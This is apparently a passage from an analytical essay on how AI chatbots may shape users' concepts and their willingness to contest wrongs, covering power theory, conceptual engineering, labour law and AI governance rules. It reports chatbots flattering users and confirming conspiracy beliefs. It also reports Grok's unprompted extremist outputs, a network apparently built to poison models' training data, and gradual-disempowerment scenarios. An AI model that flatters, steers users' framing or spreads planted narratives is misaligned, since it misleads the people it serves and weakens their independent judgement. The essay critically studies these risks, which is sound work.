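| Supply | Whoever controls an AI system, or the text it learns from, affects which concepts it offers | Good: developers can instruct a model, and extra training on scripted news changed one model's idea of democracy |
| Uptake | Users take those concepts into their own speech and thought | Good for words, short-term for opinions, none yet for concepts |
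| Recognition | The concepts change what users notice or judge to be wrong | Moderate, but from research without AI, such as the experiments on broadened concepts of harm |
| Contest | Users challenge less as a result | Weak: nobody has traced a fall in complaints to an AI system's wording |
| Persistence | The effect survives time, rival sources and experience | Mixed: the effects of China's textbooks lasted for years, but "delve" rose and fell within a few |

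The argument fails if any one of its premises is false. The most serious gap in the evidence concerns uptake, the premise that users adopt the system's concepts. But researchers have barely looked for changes in users' concepts, so this gap is not strong evidence against the argument.

### How do AI systems differ from earlier media?

Schools and state broadcasters have long taught whole countries the same phrases, but AI companies can reach people in many countries at once. ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users by December 2026, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), a Chinese report that cites Bloomberg. Google's Gemini app passed a billion monthly users that August, according to a company announcement quoted in IBTimes Australia's *Google's Gemini App Surpasses 1 Billion Monthly Users, Becoming Fastest-Growing Product Ever* (2026). Weekly and monthly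 figures are not directly comparable, as TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* notes.

The research firm Sensor Tower compares AI assistants using a single measure. Business Standard's *ChatGPT market share slips below 50% as Gemini, Claude gain ground* reports the firm's estimates for May 2026, which give ChatGPT 46.4 per cent of the market, Gemini 27.7 per cent and Anthropic's Claude 10.3 per cent. Three companies therefore held about 84 per cent. The estimates are rough, since Sensor Tower counted 662 million Gemini users in 25 markets in a month when Google claimed 900 million worldwide. They also don't measure influence, since someone who uses a chatbot only to convert recipes still counts as a user.

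AI systems also supply wording earlier than newspapers do, because people often turn to a chatbot while they are still working out what they think. In the experiments on biased writing assistants, people's opinions shifted even after a warning. A friend or a priest can influence half-formed thoughts in the same way, but an AI system can do so with hundreds of millions of people.

An AI system's answers are harder to check than a textbook, where anyone can count how often the word "election" appears. The answers are private, depend on how the user words the question, and may change when the company updates the model. Lund and Teel (2026), in *AI Literacy*, add that users cannot see the training data and design behind an answer, and that personalisation makes the effects harder to detect. Researchers can send a model test questions, as Waight and colleagues did about China, but they have to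 guess which questions matter.

People who repeat an AI system's phrases give them their own credibility, and their shared wording can be mistaken for independent agreement. Liapis and Panagopoulos draw on research showing that groups reason better if their members do not agree too early. If ten colleagues use the phrase "flexible scheduling" because they got it from the same chatbot, an eleventh who was about to object to weekend work may think the other ten have accepted working weekends.

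### Does unplanned drift count as power?

The argument covers two kinds of case. In the first, a government or company deliberately uses an AI system to keep people quiet. For example, a government might license only assistants that describe strikes as a threat to public order. This would be a clear case of the third dimension of power if it worked against workers' interests and kept them from forming a grievance. The officials would know what they wanted and could have done otherwise.

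A deliberate slant can be consistent, and a government can reinforce it by blocking other sources. It is also easier to expose than an unintended one, because employees can leak the instructions behind it. The pro-Russian network of websites described earlier is probably an attempt to influence models, but nobody has shown that such an attempt made a population less willing to protest. The closest evidence comes from China's textbooks, which had modest effects on students' opinions despite years of required study.

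In the other kind of case, nobody intends the result. For instance, human raters may reward tactful answers, and the model may then describe a shouting manager as "difficult". This can still be power in Lukes's sense, because the company could find out the consequences and act differently. It can give its model a hundred descriptions of bullying, count how many replies use the word "bullying", and retrain the model if too few do. Once such tests are practical, a company that never runs them is in the same position as the drug company whose scientists could have investigated.

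Several companies' models may share the habit, so if one company corrected its model, its customers might still pick up "difficult" from colleagues who used the others. Each company could then exercise power in what Lukes calls the operative sense, even though none could change the outcome alone.

Lukes's definition of power does not cover drift that no person or organisation could have prevented. Once users have made a phrase into a norm, it might survive even if every company retrained its models. Lukes would attribute this to social structure. His later account of power as a capacity also allows for unintended effects, but it still requires somebody to hold that capacity. Haslanger's idea of shared tools that people need in order to cooperate fits such drift better.

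In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) propose treating some AI systems as actors in society, alongside people, states and businesses. Citing Lukes, they describe such systems as wielding power themselves. They are describing how the systems function and make no claim about whether they are conscious. But Lukes ties power to responsibility, and it makes little sense to hold a model responsible for failing to investigate its effects. Naming the model as the actor could also draw attention away from the company that trained it.

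The distinction between a model's replies and a habit people share affects the available remedies more than it affects what people notice. Workers can demand that a company change its model's replies, but they have nobody to petition about a habit that everyone has picked up.

### What if culture no longer depended on people?

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) present the most ambitious version of the unplanned case in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that people could gradually lose their influence over the economy, culture and governments, without any AI system seizing power, because these institutions would stop needing them. Companies and states would adopt AI because it was useful, and those that held back would fall behind.

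One argument about culture is that ideas have so far needed people to repeat them. Ideas that helped people, such as recipes or ways of settling disputes, often spread for that reason, while ideas that badly damaged a community tended to disappear when that community lost out to others. AI systems can now also produce, select and pass on cultural material, so an idea may spread because models reproduce it easily, even if it doesn't help people. It may also spread too fast for people to learn to resist it, in the way they slowly learned to recognise spam.

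One small example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Users could then get models from other companies to behave like Sydney with a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that this did little harm.

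Losing this check on harmful ideas would matter less for quiescence than for culture in general. The check removes ideas that ruin whole communities, but an idea that keeps some members quiet may help the rest prosper. The phrase "miners' asthma", for example, lasted for decades without hurting the coal industry. People who noticed the harm and argued about it, such as the campaigning doctors, protected miners better than this check did. Kulveit and colleagues also count criticism and education among the ways people steer culture. If AI systems increasingly chose what people read, fewer people might come across such criticism.

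Much of the paper concerns people's power to act rather than their concepts. People could recognise every wrong done to them and still be unable to do anything about it. West Virginia's miners won a law within weeks in 1969 partly because nobody could dig the coal without them. If machines do the work, a strike costs the owner little. A state that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to respond to its citizens, as is true now of some governments with large oil revenues. Its police might also use AI to predict a protest and stop it before it starts.

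This is a forecast, and the paper supports it mainly with historical comparisons. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measurements that would help test their scenario, such as the share of widely read or watched material that people still make. Their work describes plausible ways AI could weaken people's ability to challenge social arrangements, but does not yet provide data to support that claim.

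### Evidence from 1.5 million conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They examined whether talking to a chatbot could lead people to believe false things, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude.

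The researchers could not observe what users really valued, the same difficulty Lukes has with real interests, so they mostly measured the potential for a conversation to have one of these effects. To protect privacy, they used language models to read the conversations. The first model set aside those with no bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones, and a second rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. On a test set, more than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, since "mild" would pass where a person had chosen "moderate".

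About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 per cent) had severe potential to lead the user to false beliefs. The rates for value judgements and actions were lower, but above one in 10,000. In 0.048 per cent of conversations the user appeared to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018 per cent she appeared to have acted against her own values, for example by sending a message written by Claude and regretting it. The rate of moderate or severe potential of any kind reached about 8 per cent in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but was below 1 per cent in those about software, which made up roughly 40 per cent of all use.

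These rates are small, but they apply to a large number of conversations. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for false beliefs.

The problems they found were mostly the opposite of quiescence. Claude tended to agree with users who already felt wronged. It sometimes confirmed users' beliefs that family members or intelligence services were conspiring against them. At other times it called a partner "toxic", "narcissistic" or "gaslighting" after hearing only one side. A woman whose partner abuses her may find such a word useful, but if chatbots apply it to every inconsiderate boyfriend, they dilute the concept in the way Morgan fears.

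The study would probably miss the harm that Lukes describes. If a worker asks how to cope with unpaid weekend shifts and gets sound advice about sleep and planning, the rating model would be unlikely to find any distortion, even though the reply never mentions that her employer may owe her money. Low rates in this study are therefore weak evidence that chatbots do not keep people from complaining.

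User ratings are more worrying. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential got a higher than average share of thumbs-up votes, as did those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. People who do not know that a reply has misled them have no reason to mark it down, so a company that trained its model on such votes could make the problem worse. In a test on 360 invented prompts, however, Anthropic's own model of user preferences did not strongly encourage or discourage such replies. The rates in the rated sample rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers cannot say why, but users may have become more willing to confide in a chatbot.

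The study covers one company's product and treats each conversation separately, so it cannot show what people did afterwards. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) compares ten models using 48,540 conversations with simulated users, on measures that include autonomy and emotional dependence. It can show how the models differ, but not how real people respond to them.

### How one person can make or break a protest

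An effect on very few people could still matter if others are waiting to see who protests first, as in Kuran's account of revolutions. The sociologist Mark Granovetter published the underlying threshold model in 1978. The following example uses invented numbers.

A hundred people at a company have to work unpaid weekend shifts. Each will protest only if she thinks the shifts are wrong and the number already protesting has reached her threshold. The workers' thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. If everybody thinks the shifts are wrong, the worker with a threshold of 0 starts, the one with a threshold of 1 joins her, and so on until all 100 are protesting.

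Now suppose one worker comes to see the shifts as normal flexibility after using an AI system. If her threshold is 1, only one person protests, because the next worker needs to see two. If her threshold is 50, 50 people protest. If it is 99, the other 99 still protest.

At a second company, ten people have a threshold of 0, and ten more have a threshold at each of 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 85. Ten people start, five more than the next group needs, and every later group has the same margin. If any five workers decided not to protest, the other 95 still would. But if six of the first ten decided not to, only four people would start, and nobody else would join them.

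In a survey, 99 per cent of workers at the first company would say the shifts were wrong, compared with 95 per cent at the second. Yet only one person might protest at the first company, while 95 might protest at the second. The average effect on opinion is therefore a poor guide to whether people will protest. Influence may shrink at each step between supplying a concept and people recognising a problem, then grow suddenly when people decide whether to contest it.

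In this model, an AI system could also make a protest larger. If a chatbot's reply convinced the worker with a threshold of 1 that her employer owed her money, a protest of one would become a protest of 100. People who are ready to protest first probably also have the firmest opinions, which would make them harder to influence than the model assumes. Real people also care who is protesting, as well as how many.

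### Rivals, backlash and experience

Competition makes it hard for any one company to control a population's concepts. ChatGPT's market share fell from 65.3 per cent in December 2024 to 46.4 per cent in May 2026, according to Sensor Tower estimates reported by Business Standard. Grok's tool for explaining posts leaned the opposite way politically from most models in the study of rewritten messages. Anyone who distrusts an answer can ask another system the same question.

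But people rarely check an answer that seems complete, and companies train rival models on much of the same web text, so several models may leave out the same concept. Many people also use whichever assistant comes with their phone. Business Standard's *AI Assistant Market* reports that 81 per cent of users of Google's Gemini have devices that run Android, Google's operating system, compared with 70 per cent of ChatGPT users. Gemini is popular on iPhones too, so coming with the phone explains only part of its growth. Competition offers much less protection against a government that can decide which AI systems its citizens may use.

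Users can also turn against a product, which gives companies a commercial reason not to annoy them. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026) relays a report that ChatGPT's growth slowed in autumn 2025 after a backlash against its GPT-5 model, though competition also increased. But those users were reacting to a change they could see. Most participants in the experiments with biased assistants didn't notice the bias, and Claude's users tended to approve of the conversations that worried Sharma and colleagues. Backlash is therefore a better defence against clumsy official wording than against a slant that people find agreeable.

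Direct experience is harder to override. Russians became much more worried about Ukraine when the government called up reservists, whatever it called the invasion. A miner will notice that he is out of breath, whatever words are used to describe it. But he may still be wrong about the cause, as Wendy Sanford was when she blamed herself for her depression. Other wrongs can be seen only by comparison. A woman can read her pay slip every month without finding out that the men beside her earn more. People who depend on a chatbot for the explanation or the comparison have little direct experience with which to correct it.

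### AI that gives people the words they lack

An AI system may also give people a name for what they are experiencing, as Sanford's workshop did for her. A woman who is miserable after giving birth can describe her symptoms to a chatbot without knowing the term "postpartum depression", and the reply will probably mention it. The censorship experiment in Beijing showed that people seldom look for ideas whose value they have never had a chance to discover, and the chatbot removes that obstacle.

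Chen, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Surfacing and Applying Meaning*, built a chatbot for this purpose with LGBTQ+ people in Taiwan, where same-sex marriage has been legal since 2019 but hostility remains common. They interviewed ten people about their experience of social media, then designed the chatbot in workshops with eight. It retrieves relevant material from an outside collection before replying, so it does not depend only on what the model learned in training. Eleven people tried it. They said it helped them see hostile posts differently and put their own experiences into words. They wanted help expressing themselves but did not want the chatbot to speak for them.

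This evidence is encouraging but limited. The groups were tiny, and showing that this design caused the results would require comparing it with an ordinary chatbot or a sympathetic friend. Chen and colleagues also set out to help people find concepts, which a company selling a general assistant may not do.

General assistants make expert knowledge cheaper. Lund and Teel accept that people of modest means can now get legal and medical information they once had to buy from professionals. But they argue that educated users gain more, because they are better at questioning how an answer frames a problem, and that the best models cost money. Only about one in twelve of ChatGPT's weekly users pays for it, according to figures in IT之家. This inequality is real, but Lund and Teel seem to underrate what less educated and non-paying users gain. A cleaner who learns that "wage theft" is a recognised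 complaint can take it to a union or a lawyer, even if she never asks how the model was trained.

How much a model helps people also depends on their language. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (Khanna and Li, 2025) compares how widely 7,613 languages are spoken with how much text each has online. Javanese has more than 69 million speakers but a much smaller online presence than Icelandic, which has about 320,000 speakers. Models therefore have less text from which to learn the concepts that Javanese speakers developed themselves. Many of those speakers can ask in Indonesian instead, but they may then get someone else's way of classifying the problem.

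A model also learns mainly from what people have written. In early 1974, Carmita Wood could not have learned the term "sexual harassment" from one, because hardly anybody had used it in print. Farley's students found the pattern by telling each other about their jobs. If each of them had described her boss to a chatbot instead, she might have received good advice about her own case and never discovered that the others had the same complaint. The company running the chatbot could have found the pattern, since Sharma and colleagues' method groups similar conversations from many users without identifying anyone. Publishing such patterns could help people to recognise shared grievances, which the company would otherwise know more about than the people who had them.

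At present, a chatbot probably gives most people more concepts for objecting than it takes away, because its training text contains the vocabulary of many past campaigns and its replies tend to agree with the user. This judgement rests on indirect evidence, since nobody has measured both effects in the same population. It would be least likely to hold in a country where the government controlled the only chatbot, and for harms whose cause people cannot see for themselves.

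## Who may change shared concepts, and what keeps them open to challenge?

A company whose chatbot can teach people a helpful concept, such as "postpartum depression", can also teach them a harmful one. Anyone who tries to repair a population's concepts exercises power over that population in Lukes's later sense, even with good intentions. People may also disagree about what counts as a repair.

### Should concepts be hard to change?

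Philosophers who write about conceptual engineering, the deliberate assessment and revision of concepts, often regret that it is hard to get a population to adopt a better concept. Queloz and Bieber (2021), in *Conceptual Engineering and the Politics of Implementation*, think we should be glad that it is hard. Societies could make it easier. In medicine, the World Health Organization already does so by regularly revising an international classification of diseases that doctors, insurers and regulators share. A government could in principle do the same for every area of life by setting up what Queloz and Bieber call a Ministry of Conceptual Engineering. They give two reasons why it should not.

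One concern is that power over shared concepts could be abused. Queloz and Bieber follow the political theorist Judith Shklar, who thought institutions should have only as much power as we would risk seeing in the wrong hands. They cite Victor Klemperer, who recorded the language of Nazi Germany. He wrote that for twelve years people had increasingly used "heroism" only for military bravery. After the war he met young people who sincerely wanted to correct their education but fell back into Nazi ways of thinking as soon as heroism came up.

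The other reason is that a government that could decide what citizens mean by "legitimate" could choose a definition that its own conduct always satisfied. Citizens would still vote, but their consent would no longer limit the government's power, because that power would have produced it. Queloz and Bieber think this would be true even if an elected parliament instructed the ministry, because the ministry would influence how voters thought at the next election.

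One objection to making concepts hard to change is that it protects those that are already oppressive. Queloz and Bieber answer that the people who benefit from such concepts tend to be powerful, so they would probably capture any new mechanism for changing them. That is a good argument against a ministry for changing concepts, but slow change still harms people, as it harmed women like Carmita Wood.

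Queloz and Bieber accept central control where people badly need a common terminology, as in law and medicine. Even there, they want the control to stay within its field, those who change a concept to say openly that they are doing so, and others to be able to vote them out. They also accept that schools teach children arithmetic partly by compulsion, but would object to teaching a concept of justice that way.

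The philosopher Christian Nimtz replies that they overstate the danger because they consider only control from the top. People often use a word a certain way because people they trust use it that way and think others should too. A reformer can persuade these trusted people with reasons, then persuade everyone else that these people are worth following. Nimtz admits that this method has a dark version, in which a self-appointed group threatens to shame anyone who uses the word differently, and that the dark version may work better. He also concedes that his method will fail for words like "liberal", because political opponents do not trust the same people.

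Queloz and Bieber are closer to Nimtz than they seem, because they object to enforcing concepts and want reformers to have to persuade people, which is what Nimtz recommends. He does show that conceptual change may be possible without a ministry or threats. But a trade association could use his method as easily as a civil rights group could, and most of the people it reached would adopt the concept without having considered the case for it.

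### Changing people's concepts for their own good

Kitsik (2022), in *Epistemic Paternalism via Conceptual Engineering*, is concerned about reformers who try to improve how other people think by relying on assumptions about how those people's minds work, without consulting them. She compares this to a doctor who wants a patient to have an operation and so chooses to say that 99 per cent of patients survive rather than that 1 per cent die. Even if the operation is a good idea, the patient could reasonably feel that the doctor has taken over her decision. The doctor could have recommended the operation openly and explained why.

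Kitsik argues that reformers can tell people how concepts affect their thinking and suggest a new one, with reasons. This is her reply to defenders of such methods, who can point out that chance or someone with worse motives will otherwise shape people's concepts. She allows that stronger reasons can outweigh the objection to such methods, and illustrates this with two imaginary campaigns. The first uses social pressure as well as argument to stop people from using rape as a metaphor for winning at sport. She thinks this is probably justified, because such metaphors encourage beliefs about rape that are clearly false and harm victims. In the second, activists lobby institutions to redefine "man" and "woman" in terms of social advantage and disadvantage, and dismiss objections as a conservative backlash. She finds this harder to justify because reasonable people disagree about which aspects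 of gender deserve attention.

Kitsik acknowledges that a campaign cannot reason with every member of a large population. A chatbot can come closer, so its developer has less excuse for steering people covertly. Suppose a woman whose manager shouts at her every week asks a chatbot how to be less sensitive. A developer who wants users to recognise bullying could have the model call this bullying as if that were beyond dispute. By Kitsik's standard, the model would do better to explain why many workplace policies would class it as bullying and let her decide whether the description fits. A model cannot explain every word it uses, but it could explain those that might affect whether someone complains.

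### Authority from the people who use a concept

Smyth argues in *The New Philosopher-Kings* that predicting good results is not enough to show that a reformer is entitled to change other people's concepts. He thinks people have a claim to keep concepts that form part of their identity. For example, "gay" once meant carefree and later became a slur, but homosexual people reclaimed it and built lives and communities around it. A reformer might believe that the world would be happier without categories of sexual orientation. Under Smyth's test, she may try to abolish the category "gay" only if most gay people, once reflective and well informed, would have strong reasons of their own to support the change.

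Adding a concept requires much less authority. When the philosopher Kate Manne proposed "himpathy" to name excessive sympathy with powerful men, she took nothing away from anyone. Smyth treats "sexual harassment" as the same kind of addition.

Smyth's test leads back to the dispute about real interests. Some married people objected to extending "marriage" to same-sex couples, and Smyth answers that disgust and factual mistakes distorted most of these objections. He says a more rational version of the objector would have no significant problem with the change. Polsby would have replied that anyone can invent a more rational opponent who agrees with them. Smyth's answer is more convincing where he identifies a specific mistake, such as the belief that people choose to be homosexual, because researchers can check whether people without that belief object less. It is less convincing against someone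 who knows the facts and objects on religious grounds.

Queloz (2022), in *Function-Based Conceptual Engineering and the Authority Problem*, ties a concept's authority to the concerns people had before anyone tried to reform it. He borrows Wittgenstein's analogy that someone who asks for a bread knife does not want a razor blade just because it is sharper. "Coal workers' pneumoconiosis" is more precise than "black lung", but it may be less useful to a miner who wants to know whether his work ruined his lungs and who will pay.

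### Is a driver for Uber an employee?

Labour law is a good test of these positions because it gives employees rights, such as a minimum wage, that self-employed people lack. Uber and similar companies have long argued that their drivers are self-employed. In 2019 California passed a law, AB5, that treats workers as employees unless the company can show, among other things, that it does not control their work and that the work lies outside its usual business. Uber, Lyft and other companies then spent more than $200 million supporting Proposition 22, a ballot measure that made app-based drivers independent contractors with some guaranteed pay and benefits. Voters approved it in November 2020.

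Accountability distinguishes AB5 from Proposition 22, whereas Queloz and Bieber's first two checks do not, since both measures changed a legal category in public. At first, AB5 counted freelance writers as employees if they wrote more than 35 pieces a year for any one publication. Writers complained that they were losing work, and the legislature removed the limit within a year. Proposition 22 is harder to correct because legislators need a seven-eighths majority in each house to amend it. The companies won the vote fairly under California's rules, but they also made it difficult for a later majority to reverse the result.

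Smyth gives the most weight to the drivers' own reasons, which conflict. Many drivers wanted to choose their hours, while others wanted sick pay and a reliable wage. Employment law does not require fixed shifts, but the companies said they would have to introduce them. So whether well-informed drivers had strong reasons to support AB5 depends partly on whether the companies were right. Nimtz's method would probably not have settled this, because drivers who trust a union and drivers who trust Uber turn to different people for guidance.

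Britain already had a third category, "worker", which brings a minimum wage and paid holiday but no protection against unfair dismissal. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court ruled that Uber's drivers were workers. In Smyth's terms, a country that introduced such a category would be adding a concept and so would need less authority than California did. But people can still lose protection when a category is added, because employers may use it for those who would otherwise have been employees.

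The British case also shows one way to limit a company's control over a category. Uber's contracts described its drivers as independent businesses. In 2016, an employment tribunal complained of "fictions, twisted language and even brand new terminology" in the company's documents. The Supreme Court later held that judges should not start from the written contract, which Uber had drafted. It looked instead at what the company did, such as setting the fares.

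Kitsik's objection applies less to these laws than to attempts to change how drivers see themselves. A driver can know that she is legally a contractor and still think the company treats her as an employee. If Uber calls her a "partner" for its own benefit, the wrong is closer to what Shields calls conceptual domination than to paternalism.

Of the four positions, Queloz and Bieber's gives lawmakers the most practical guidance, because anyone can check whether a definition has a public author and a realistic procedure for changing it. Smyth's position usefully adds that lawmakers should find out what drivers want and why.

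### Rules for AI systems

China regulates what AI systems may say to the public. Under measures in force since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the public must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that would undermine state power or national unity. Services that could influence public opinion also need a security assessment. A 2024 technical document, the basis for a national standard in force since November 2025, explains how developers should test their models. At least 90 per cent of a sample of answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions on one list and no more than 5 per cent of those on another, which covers subjects such as China's political system. To comply, a developer must therefore have its model give acceptable answers about politics rather than avoid the subject.

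The United States has used government purchasing to influence language models. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", under which agencies should buy only models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. But the order also describes diversity, equity and inclusion as a destructive ideology, and lists "unconscious bias", "intersectionality" and "systemic racism" among its concepts. The order covers only what the government buys, though a company may find it cheaper to sell everyone the same model.

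OpenAI and Anthropic have written their own rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced an earlier version, models should help users make their own best decisions and not steer them with an agenda. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* reports that this version also ruled out steering users by selective emphasis or omission. Businesses that build on OpenAI's models could customise them but could not secretly promote an agenda while claiming to be neutral.

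In January 2026 Anthropic published a new "constitution" for Claude. Nolan (2026) reports that the company wanted to explain its reasons to the model instead of giving it a list of principles. On contested political subjects, Anthropic asks Claude to use neutral terms, offer balanced information and generally keep its opinions to itself. It also wants Claude to encourage independent thinking. Anthropic concedes in *Claude's Constitution* that Claude may not always behave as intended, and promises to report discrepancies, for example in the "system cards" that accompany its models. The document covers the general-access models, and Anthropic says some specialised ones do not fully fit it.

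China's rules favour particular political conclusions. The American order requires neutrality but names only one side's concepts as a threat to it. The two companies mostly describe a way of answering, without saying which words are neutral or who decides.

| Rules | Who checks compliance | What outsiders can see | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's measures | The developer, then the internet regulator | The published rules and the models' answers, but not the developers' test questions | The regulator can keep a service off the market or suspend it |
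| US procurement order | The agency that buys the model | The order, the answers and any documents the agency or seller releases | The agency can end the contract and charge the seller for removing the model |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | OpenAI | The Spec, the answers and the tests OpenAI publishes | OpenAI can retrain the model or cut off a business that breaks its policies |
| Anthropic's constitution | Anthropic | The constitution, the answers and the discrepancies Anthropic reports | Anthropic can retrain the model |

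The obvious weakness of the companies' rules is that the companies assess themselves. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's replies showed political bias. But OpenAI defined bias, wrote the test questions and used its own model to grade the answers, and outsiders cannot repeat the estimate on real conversations. The legal scholar Yuval Shany finds similar gaps at Anthropic. He objects in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that the constitution contains little about how the company uses it in training, and that its section on more specific guidelines is brief and abstract. Users therefore cannot tell whether Claude's choice of words comes from the constitution, a guideline or the training text.

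### Why is "neutral" wording disputed?

Suppose a driver asks a chatbot whether she can claim sick pay, and the chatbot has to choose a word for her. Calling her an "employee" or an "independent contractor" presupposes an answer to her question, and "partner" is the company's word. If she drives sixty hours a week for one app, she may resent even the impartial-sounding "gig worker", because it suggests that her work is casual.

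People may mean different things by a "neutral" term. They might mean one that both sides accept, which lets either side veto a word. They might mean the official term, but a government can choose a term that favours itself, as Russia did when it called its invasion of Ukraine a "special military operation". Or they might mean the most common term, which favours whoever has published most.

Describing what happened instead of categorizing it avoids some of these disputes. In 2013 the Associated Press, whose style guide many American newspapers follow, stopped using "illegal immigrant". It told writers to specify how a person had entered the country illegally, and did not adopt "undocumented" either. Some conservatives still thought it had taken a side. Description can also leave out the connection between events, such as the pattern that Connie Korbel missed for years.

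People can disagree about which facts deserve a concept at all. Someone who believes that institutions can disadvantage Black people without any official intending it needs a term like "systemic racism" to say so, while someone who rejects that explanation will regard the term as a political claim. A model that always uses the term favours the first person, and one that never uses it makes her case harder to state. If the model uses it only when a user asks about it, only people who already know the term benefit. No default vocabulary would satisfy everyone, so developers should not present theirs as neutral. They could publish the terms they have chosen for the most disputed subjects, with their reasons, so that critics can contest specific choices.

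### Which safeguards protect which link?

Competition between independent developers helps keep shared concepts open to challenge, and so do models that anyone can download and modify. In 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek to answer questions it had avoided because of Chinese censorship. But all the models may omit the same concept, and a government can block foreign models.

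Publishing a model's instructions lets outsiders trace slanted answers to those instructions. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions and started publishing them. When Grok praised Hitler that July, readers could see that xAI had recently told it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. xAI then deleted that instruction. But published instructions do not show what a model learned in training. Publishing them also probably helps journalists and regulators more than individual users, since warning people about biased writing assistants did not protect them.

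Audits can reveal some of what instructions leave out. An outside auditor could check how often several models, in several languages, tell people who describe unpaid overtime that their employer may owe them money, and repeat the test after every update. The choice of auditor affects what gets tested. In September 2025 an American government centre reported that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as American models did. The finding is useful, but the centre chose which narratives to test, and a Chinese auditor would have chosen others. An audit designed by employers and workers together would be harder to dismiss, though it still could not test for a concept that nobody has thought of yet.

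A chatbot could offer more than one way of seeing a problem. It might tell a woman whose manager shouts at her that some people would call this a clash of personalities and others bullying, and explain what would support each view. This should weaken the influence of any one frame, since framing effects on attitudes are less than half as large when people meet competing frames. Doing this for every question would be a mistake, because a miner who asks whether coal dust damages lungs needs a direct answer. The developer also still chooses which alternatives the chatbot offers.

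Institutions can make their definitions easier to revise. A law could require legislators to review a disputed category after five years, and an employer could invite objections whenever it updates its harassment policy. Opponents of a good definition can also use these reviews to weaken the protection it provides. Still, people can correct mistakes more easily under such rules than under one that requires a seven-eighths majority for any change.

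People need places where they can compare experiences and try out new terms without their employer listening. The political theorist Nancy Fraser calls such groups "subaltern counterpublics" and credits feminist ones with terms including "sexism" and "sexual harassment". These groups also need ways to take their ideas to a wider public, as Farley's group did by holding its meeting in Ithaca. Fraser warns that some counterpublics are themselves undemocratic.

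Such spaces may need legal protection. American federal law protects most private-sector employees who discuss pay and working conditions with each other, even without a union, but it excludes independent contractors. A driver who is legally a contractor therefore lacks this protection when she discusses with other drivers whether they should be classified as employees.
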